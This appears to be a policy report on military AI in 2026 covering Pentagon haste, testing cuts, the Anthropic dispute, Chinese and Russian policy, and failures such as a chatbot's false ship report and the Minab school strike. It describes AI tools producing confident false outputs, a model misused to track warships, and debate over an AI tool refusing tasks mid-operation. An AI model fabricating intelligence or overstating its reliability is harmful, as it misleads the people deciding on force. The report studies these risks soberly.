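American troops have died before because the Pentagon was slow to buy safer equipment. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently asked for trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect the blast of roadside bombs, which were becoming the deadliest weapon against them. The Pentagon made the trucks its top buying priority only in May 2007, after Robert Gates became defence secretary. The trucks were top-heavy and some rolled over, but soldiers were still far safer in them than in the vehicles they replaced. An extra year of trials to fix the rollovers would have led to more deaths than it prevented.

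The same could be true of software that spots attack drones. Hegseth also argues for new models partly because of reliability, since the strategy describes them as becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If that is right, a unit that cautiously keeps a well-tested old model may make more mistakes than one that hastily adopts a new model.

Whether this argument holds depends on the system. Suppose a tool would save ten lives a month but has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault that would kill 50 people. If the fault exists, another month of trials has a 50% chance of finding it. The trials would prevent 2.5 deaths on average, but ten people would die because of the delay, so the army should field the tool now. If the fault could instead set off a clash between two states that killed 5,000 people, the same trials would prevent 250 deaths on average, so the army should wait. The strategy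 applies one ranking of risks to both kinds of system, which is its main weakness as a guide to safety.

### Fewer independent testers

The office best placed to tell these cases apart has shrunk. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed forces to judge their own weapons. The services run most of the trials, but the director's staff approve the plans for major programmes, watch the trials and report the results to both Congress and the defence secretary.

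In May 2025 Hegseth cut this staff from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, and Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless.

The budget request for 2027 goes further and would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The same request would give the Pentagon's drone office about 240 times its previous budget. Although smaller staffs can do good work and duplicated testing wastes time, fewer people would be available to review a far larger number of new autonomous systems that need independent review.

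Hegseth also plans to put the services' separate drone programmes under an Autonomous Warfare Command, announced on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners intend to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. Its mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should spend more on defeating a drone than the drone cost.

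A new command of this kind requires legislation. The planners write that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The plan could improve safety, because one headquarters could train operators to a common standard and notice when the same drone fails in the same way in the Army and the Navy. The mission statement doesn't give it that task, and a command accountable for the number of drones in service would need an outside body to check its work.

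### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also limit how a military uses AI, and in 2026 the Pentagon fought Anthropic's attempt to do so. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Early that year the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its January strategy had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

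Anthropic refused to lift its bans on the government using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human intervention. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He was appealing partly to the Pentagon's own interest in reliable weapons.

The Pentagon replied that defence software must be available for anything the law allows. Elected officials and the courts decide what is lawful, and a company that adds its own rules takes part of that decision away from them. A commander also can't easily plan around a tool that might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) quotes Hegseth's promise that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims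 of Big Tech".

Hegseth made that promise on 27 February while declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the statute the Pentagon may have relied on concerns the risk that an adversary could sabotage a system or spy through it. The government had also threatened to use emergency production powers to make Anthropic supply its technology. That threat is hard to reconcile with the declaration, because it implies that the military cannot do without Claude, which the declaration treats as a danger.

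In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Units with no workable alternative could ask for an exemption if they submitted a plan for limiting the risk. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes contracts lawyer Franklin Turner on how hard it is for suppliers to certify that their software contains no trace of a company.

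In mid-July, the Air Force sent many of the largest contractors a letter ordering them to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) attributes the order to the Air Force Research Laboratory and gives the end of September as the deadline for the whole department. Within a month, the contractors heard that they could disregard the order for now.

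The National Security Agency kept access to Anthropic's Mythos model even though the government had formally declared the company a security risk. Senior officials at the agency argued that finding flaws in the Pentagon's own networks would be much harder without the model. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* quotes a recently departed official who said that shutting it down would have been "unilateral disarmament". This is the reasoning of an arms race, because the agency judged that falling behind would be worse than the risk of using the supplier.

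Two courts then reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked the measures before her. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the military free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, finding "ample support" for it.

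On 20 October, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They argued that the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before any formal process, and that the ruling would let future governments punish any contractor that fell out of favour. They also complained that the department had never weighed the specific risks of the two uses Anthropic had refused. The designation was still in force when they filed their brief.

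Other companies accepted different terms. OpenAI's agreement bars the Pentagon from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, the agreement appears to allow the models to direct autonomous weapons that pass the directive's review.

A company's refusal would be a poor substitute for a public rule, because Anthropic answers to its owners and customers, and a rival can replace it within months. The dispute matters for safety mainly because it shows other suppliers how the government may punish them for objecting. Engineers at Sandia angered powerful officials by pressing for repairs to nuclear warheads, but the government did not forbid other contractors to do business with their laboratory.

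### What units do with these orders

Air Force Times spoke to Pentagon staff and contractors who considered Anthropic's tools better than the alternatives. Some were slow to obey the removal order, and others prepared to switch back once the dispute was over.

By September, however, about 90 per cent of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others, according to Michael in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). This included everything on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for helping commanders find targets and follow a battle. Michael said that its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

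Michael also said it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, whoever made it. That is a sound argument for safety as well as speed, because models from different developers are less likely to share a fault. But a unit gets this benefit only if it compares their answers, and quickly replacing a model in a targeting system has its own risks. Michael's praise covered speed and users' preferences, but not how often the new models were wrong.

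Everyday use of AI lags well behind the strategy. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude on a home computer took four hours on government systems, which did not allow the official to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. In July, though, the department had been training sailors in Hawaii to build agents. Another official refuses to see staff who have not run their work through an AI model at least once. In some offices, old computer systems limit AI use more than any safety rule does, and that limit will disappear as the equipment improves.

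### What Congress has proposed

The strongest attempt to turn the safeguards into law is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The draft, which the committee finished on 10 June 2026, would make the review under Directive 3000.09 a legal requirement and so put it outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority.

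The draft would also explain what human judgement means in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end its attack and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. A new repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which the January strategy does not call for. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

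The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and recommends a joint command for robotics and autonomous systems. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, and its limits on domestic surveillance are looser than those in several rival bills. The rules on autonomy came mostly from a bill by Reed and fellow Democrat Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them into the draft. This suggests that people who want to win the race can still agree on testing.

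The draft makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The legal duty will have little effect if the office lacks the staff to carry it out. The next table shows who can lift each of the American safeguards.

| Safeguard | Basis | How it could weaken |
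|---|---|---|
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Pentagon directive | The deputy secretary can waive it, and the department can rewrite it |
| Independent testing office | Law | Congress alone can abolish it, but the secretary can cut its staff |
| A company's limits on use | Contract | The Pentagon can demand other terms or buy elsewhere |
| Register of failures and near misses | Senate committee draft | It takes effect only if Congress passes it |

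A June 2026 presidential memorandum names no company, but several experts told Breaking Defense (2026) that the dispute with Anthropic had clearly influenced it and that the administration wanted more leverage in future disputes with AI contractors.

### China's official caution

China has published no order as frank as Hegseth's memo and no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Outsiders have to judge its policy from diplomatic papers, military journals and purchases, which makes any comparison with the United States uneven.

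In a position paper for a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021, the Chinese government urged states, especially major powers, to be prudent with military AI and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also argued that people should keep control of weapons that use AI and be able to stop them at any time.

These principles restrict less than they seem to. In papers from 2018 and 2022, Chinese diplomats described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways people do not expect. If a weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable, China has offered to give up only weapons that no sensible commander would want. A swarm of drones that chose its own targets but had an off switch would then be acceptable. Under the American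 directive, the same swarm could enter service only after senior approval.

### What Chinese officers and engineers write

Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics describe many of the problems that worry Western researchers. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 59 of their articles in Chinese journals for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers complained about poor data, inadequate testing and a lack of common standards. They feared that an enemy would deceive or hack AI systems, and doubted that commanders could trust them.

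Lack of combat experience makes the data problem worse. China last fought a major war in 1979, while Hegseth's strategy lists two decades of operational data among America's main advantages. Chinese laboratories can simulate battles, but they have few real ones to check the simulations against.

The Communist Party also has a political reason to keep machines under control. Its first principle for the armed forces is that the Party commands the gun, and a system that makes its own decisions is hard to reconcile with that principle. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported on an AI commander at a military college in Shijiazhuang that could take the top role in large simulated battles. Its creators confined it to the laboratory and limited its memory so that it would forget things as a human commander does. In July 2025 the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned that humanoid robots could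 kill indiscriminately and expose their users to legal charges.

The Party's distrust of its own officers could help or harm safety. For years it has criticised commanders who cannot judge a situation or make decisions under pressure. That may tempt leaders to rely on software, even as they worry about losing control of it. The Soviet leadership also distrusted its missile crews, which is partly why it stored warheads away from the missiles, but it was not tempted to rely on software instead.

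An article about a fault also doesn't show that the armed forces will wait for it to be fixed. Many of these writers treat unreliable AI as a problem for engineers to solve while the force becomes more automated. American engineers understood the faults in their nuclear weapons for more than a decade before the armed forces fixed them, even though they had Congress and the press to help. A Chinese engineer who finds that a drone swarm is unsafe can publish in a journal or appeal to superiors, but has no independent legislature to turn to.

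### Signs of haste in China

At the Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and China's military has modernisation goals to meet by its centenary in 2027. Such a deadline can lead to the same shortcuts as an American budget deadline. It may do more harm, because an officer who reports a delay is admitting failure to the Party.

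Military purchases also suggest that AI is being adopted quickly. Researchers at the Georgetown centre counted 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024, or about four a day. In February 2025, within six weeks of the release of DeepSeek's best-known model, the state-owned arms company Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that used the Chinese model DeepSeek. Hegseth set the Pentagon's 30-day target almost a year later. Reuters found about a dozen tenders from 2025 in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek.

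A vehicle at a product launch may be years from service, however, and a contract notice doesn't show how strictly the buyer will test what it receives. Corruption is a reason to doubt those tests, because an inspector who takes bribes can pass a bad weapon even if the rules are excellent. In June 2024 the Chinese Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run the military's equipment department, for taking and paying bribes.

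The evidence only partly supports the fear that China, because it is behind, will accept more risk than the United States. Chinese writers know the dangers and China's leaders value control, but the country also has deadlines and weak independent checks. The clearest official preference for speed over caution is American, partly because the United States publishes such orders and a similar Chinese memo would probably be secret.

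### Russia

Russia argues at the United Nations that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Its diplomats accept that people should keep control, but insist that each state should decide how. In practice this leaves the Russian defence ministry to set and enforce its own standard.

Russia's defence ministry created a department for AI in 2022, a few months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the armed forces formed a separate branch for unmanned systems in November 2025. Russia is under more immediate pressure than either of its larger rivals, because it loses soldiers every day that a useful drone is late. It also finds out quickly when a drone cannot find its target in Ukraine, because that drone is of no use to the unit that launched it. This feedback makes the drones more reliable for Russia, but it gives Russian commanders much less reason to correct a drone that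 reliably hits the wrong people.

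## How AI and automation have performed in military use

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American troops prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with the help of a chatbot. No other publicly known use of military AI has come so close to causing a clash between great powers.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing people familiar with it. The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees America's special forces, and had information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered this information into a chatbot. The chatbot combined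 public sources with classified intercepts from government databases and wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

The report's formatting may have done as much harm as the original mistake. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar layout apparently made the report look like conventional intelligence. Officers had good reason to trust that layout when it meant trained people had spent hours weighing the sources, but AI can now produce it without that work.

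Four sources told CNN about the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two people said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but CNN's text, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), credits the officials.

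The story comes only from CNN's anonymous sources, and the later accounts all repeat CNN's. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the analyst's exact question is not public. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, though its use of classified intercepts suggests a government system. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not answer CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either.

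One of those sources said that the report "almost started a war". It might have, but a boarding could also have ended in an angry protest from Beijing. American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1993, long before chatbots, when it reported that the Chinese freighter Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. Because the diplomacy was slow, both governments had time to learn the truth without a fight.

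In 2026 a check by an alert person prevented a disaster, as similar checks had in several nuclear false alarms. But the check came very late, and apparently no common rule required it sooner. Officials told CNN that parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, while the January 2026 strategy called for all of them to use AI more.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

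Armed forces had trouble supervising automated systems long before they had chatbots. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and recommends which to shoot down. In its automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the descending jet as a radar-homing missile. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The software's criteria were also too broad because they covered radar-homing missiles in general, not just the types Iraq was likely to have. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way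 from the United States, so the crew could not see other units' radar data.

The next day, an American pilot fired at a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting the pilot's F-16. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. By most accounts the crew had only meant to ready the launchers, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

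The Patriots also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, according to a 2005 review by a Pentagon advisory board. Counting those missiles and the two friendly aircraft, 18 per cent of the 11 targets were friendly. The board pointed out that 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units had created millions of chances for a mistake, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. Engineers had designed the system for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation would be fatal, but in Iraq friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

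Giving people more control does not always help. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew, who were fighting gunboats at the time, believed that a fighter was diving towards them.

### Drones in Ukraine

Most military AI in Ukraine does narrower jobs than a Patriot battery. Software picks out vehicles in drone footage, or steers a drone through the last few hundred metres to its target after jamming cuts its radio link. A person usually still chooses the target, though the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* reports that both sides are rapidly fielding more autonomous drones and interceptors.

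Neither army publishes error rates. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Such figures come largely from people involved in the programmes, and they do not measure how often drones hit the wrong target.

A weapon's success rate can also fall quickly when the enemy adapts. The Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. A researcher told Congress in 2024 that Russian jamming had cut this to 6 per cent within weeks. Several American drones that had passed trials at home also did badly in Ukraine because of jamming. Skydio, one of the manufacturers, then designed its next model with the Ukrainian front in mind.

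Combat feedback is fast because a drone crew sees a miss on its screen within seconds and can send the video to the developer. The developer changes the software or the radio, another unit tries the new version, and the cycle starts again when the enemy finds a countermeasure. Ukraine also gives its units points for hits they can prove on video. The units spend the points on more drones, so makers whose drones miss soon lose customers.

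This is the best current evidence that military competition produces reliable AI. But, as on the Russian side, the feedback does little to prevent attacks on the wrong people. A crew that mistakes a farmer's van for an army truck may see a successful strike on the video and never learn of the error, so the developer can't correct it.

### Targeting in the war with Iran

The United States is using AI on a much larger scale in its campaign against Iran. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software. After a month the total was 13,000.

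One of the first day's targets was a girls' elementary school in Minab. A United Nations mission found that two American cruise missiles hit it on 28 February, killing 157 people, including 123 children, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. O'Connor puts the toll at 156, and an earlier United Nations letter cited reports of at least 168.

People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Maven then included it among the recommended targets, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's investigation. Drawing up such a list took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked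 this to staff cuts and a reduced role for their team.

The US already had information that could have prevented its strike on the Iranian primary school. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays American officials' account that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst had recorded the change in 2019, but in a system with no link to the main targeting database. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent records, but a spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence.

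Outdated records can also lead to mistaken strikes when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. So Maven may not have caused the mistake at Minab, but it let planners move a wrong record onto a strike list much faster, leaving less time for anyone to check a recent image.

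Checking 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours, or one day's work for 28 people on twelve-hour shifts. Planners could presumably have checked much of the opening day's list before the war began, so the speed of battle is a weak excuse for this error.

The Lowy Institute's article credits Maven with speeding up targeting decisions tenfold "without sacrificing analytical judgement", which is hard to believe after Minab. The few public figures on accuracy are old. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer versions are probably much better, but the Pentagon has not published results from a comparable test.

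It is unclear whether the speed gained the United States much. By July, according to O'Connor, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Many factors besides AI decide a war, but a state that gives up safety for speed should at least check that the speed helps.

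Iran's side may also benefit from American AI. Schuler reports that an Iran-linked user used Anthropic's Claude to help build a program that tracked American warships from public data. Anthropic said it had disrupted the activity.

### How haste leads to failure

Developers in a hurry usually cut the trials that seem least urgent, such as those in bad weather, in crowded airspace or against an opponent who uses deception. The system then enters service with its common faults fixed, but with undiscovered faults that appear only in rare conditions. War produces many such conditions, including some that the enemy creates on purpose.

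Software that learns from examples is especially vulnerable to this. Scharre describes an American experiment in which engineers spent several days training a robot's sensors to detect approaching Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and another dressed as a small fir tree. The robot had learned to recognise people walking, and its training had not included people behaving in these ways.

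An AI system may give no warning when it fails in unfamiliar conditions. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental program for finding missile launchers that did well on images like those in its training data. When the viewing angle changed, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 per cent. An operator who relied on that estimate would have trusted results that were mostly wrong.

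Operators often rely on automation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, students flew a simple flight simulator, some with a computer that alerted them to events and some without. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report. Those without it missed only 3 per cent of the same events, because they were watching the instruments themselves.

Better software can make this problem worse. If 999 recommendations in 1,000 are correct, an officer who checks them all carefully will almost always find nothing wrong, and will probably start to check less carefully. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught 82 per cent of an automated system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant. The participants were volunteers at a computer, but the Tornado and Minab cases suggest that military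 staff can also miss such failures.

Time pressure also encourages officers to accept recommendations, because accepting one takes a second and proving it wrong takes longer. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that war favours hasty deployment for similar reasons, though they note that the effect depends on how much safety measures slow deployment and how strongly armed forces prefer predictable systems. In Ukraine that preference is strong, at least when unpredictability means that drones repeatedly miss their targets.

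### When two systems react to each other

Suppose two countries use software to patrol a disputed strait. Each program keeps 20 per cent more drones in the area than it detects on the other side, which is a reasonable margin for defence. One country sends 10 drones. The other responds with 12, the first raises its number to about 14, and after ten responses one side has about 62. Ten responses take more than a week if officers approve one a day, which gives them time to notice the pattern and telephone each other, but less than two minutes if the programs respond every ten seconds.

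The danger comes from the combination of the two rules, not from a fault in either program. If each country kept 10 per cent fewer drones than its rival, the same ten responses would reduce the number of drones from 10 to between 3 and 4. Neither country can test the combination without knowing the other's rule.

Something like this happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, in the flash crash. An investment firm used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a rate equal to 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the selling program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

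The fall spread to shares, and at one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. Then an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. This account comes from American regulators, though the futures exchange disputed how much the selling program was to blame.

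In the market, a neutral exchange could halt both sides at once, every participant wanted trading to resume in an orderly way, and officials could undo the damage. Two hostile armed forces would have none of these safeguards, since no one could halt both sides or reverse a missile strike. But ships and drones move more slowly than share orders, and most governments still require people to approve the use of force. Runaway escalation is therefore most likely where machines already act too fast for people to intervene, as in missile defence and cyber operations. No such escalation between two military AI systems is publicly known.

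Automated systems can also escalate a conflict by following orders that made sense when a commander gave them. The Lowy Institute's article describes a thought experiment by Horowitz in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. Soviet leaders might keep their ships away if they believed this. But they could not inspect the software, so they might think the Americans were bluffing and send ships across the line. The system would then start the war it was meant to deter, even though it worked perfectly.

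Kempkey and colleagues expect failures to be harder to contain when many AI systems and people interact, because observers may struggle to see what went wrong, identify which system caused it, and step in. They call this the most speculative part of their argument.

### Missing totals

Calculating a failure rate for military AI requires the number of errors and the number of uses, and both are mostly secret. The 13,000 targets in Iran are a rare public total, but O'Connor does not say how many came from Maven's recommendations or how many were mistakes. If Minab was the only error of its kind, the rate would be one in 13,000 targets, while a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 such sites. The number of intelligence reports that analysts have written with chatbots is not public, so the false report about the ship could be one error among a hundred reports or among a million.

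Leaks are not a fair sample either. People are more likely to tell a reporter about a near-war with China than about a wrong answer that a colleague quickly caught. They are also unlikely to leak the many times that AI prevented an error, such as by spotting an ambulance that a tired analyst had missed. The known cases show that certain failures can happen and how they happen, but not whether armed forces make more mistakes with AI than without it.

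### Whether failures lead to repairs

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Pentagon's advisory board recommended giving operators more control, and the Army changed the system's software and procedures. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the Army, argued in 2017 that the Army still did not train crews well enough to supervise the automation. Fixing the equipment had been easier than providing the long, expensive training that would let a crew overrule it. The airmen killed were from the United States and its closest ally, so both governments had strong reason to investigate.

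Foreign victims can get answers too if their government is powerful. The United States apologised for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, sent an envoy to Beijing within weeks to explain it, and later paid compensation. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined several others.

The families in Minab have had no such answer. Some Pentagon officials knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials whose account 凤凰网 relayed, but by September the US government had still not said so publicly. An investigation began in March, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were calling for the findings.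 Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not published the findings by 26 November.

Central Command may have secretly linked its databases or ordered staff to check recent images, and it would have military reasons not to announce this. But other users of AI targeting cannot learn from findings they have not seen. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported less than a month after the strike that a Ukrainian drone developer regarded the danger the strike exposed as a familiar one in semi-autonomous warfare.

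Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides. Lewis added that developers do not supply features that would prevent civilian harm because armed forces rarely ask for them. By contrast, Ukrainian units constantly ask for drones that resist jamming, and get them within months.

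## Restraint between rivals: agreements, threats of sabotage and shared safety technology

An army can repair its own targeting software, but it needs its rival's cooperation to prevent a clash between their forces. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, Washington and Beijing would have had to work together quickly to resolve the mistake. Some of the arrangements that the United States and the Soviet Union made for such incidents during the Cold War worked.

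### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link on 20 June 1963, and it began operating that August. It used teletype machines instead of telephones because written messages gave leaders time to translate them and think.

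The hotline between Washington and Moscow gave each side a way to clear up misunderstandings without giving up anything that would have helped it in a war. Neither had to trust the other, since it could disbelieve any message it received. Each country made the encryption key tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its secret coding methods. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were suddenly flying towards the area.

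American and Soviet warships also shadowed each other at dangerously close range, and each navy's aircraft flew low over the other's decks. An American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after passing close to an American carrier.

On 25 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Ships watching the other navy must stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and captains must signal their manoeuvres. Naval officers from the two sides meet every year to go through complaints. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than before the agreement.

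Captains could see at once whether the other ship was keeping the rules, and either navy could have gone back to harassment if the other had cheated. Both also stood to lose ships and sailors. The agreement didn't limit the size of either fleet, so neither side fell behind by keeping it. But it didn't address disputes over territory, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea that Moscow claimed.

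### Giving a rival safer weapons

An accidental launch by the Soviet Union could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had a selfish interest in Soviet safety devices. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new coded locks on American weapons in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. In 1971 the two states promised to keep improving their safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use, and to warn each other immediately of any accident that might lead to nuclear war. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for armoured blankets and better railway wagons to protect Russian warheads in transit.

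The United States has also refused to share safety technology. In the 1990s China asked for information about coded locks, and the Clinton administration declined because answering might have revealed too much about American warheads. After 2001 the Bush administration spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, but it did not share the locks themselves. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

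The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has compared these cases, argues that simple safety technology is easier to share than complex technology. McNaughton could explain the idea of a lock in a speech, but engineers who help build a modern safety system into a warhead have to discuss how the warhead works.

Safety technology is also harder to share for AI than for nuclear weapons, where a coded lock did not make a Soviet missile more accurate. A method that makes a drone follow orders more reliably also makes it a better weapon. States can share test procedures and accident reports without giving up much advantage, but they will probably keep methods that improve reliability to themselves, because reliability is part of what they are competing for.

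### What Washington and Beijing have promised

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was a sentence in the summaries of the meeting, with no way to verify compliance. It required little of either government, because neither was known to be planning to hand the decision to a machine. It did not cover the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, where AI is more likely to cause a mistake.

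In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep the same promise. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to a weaker state that was falling behind.

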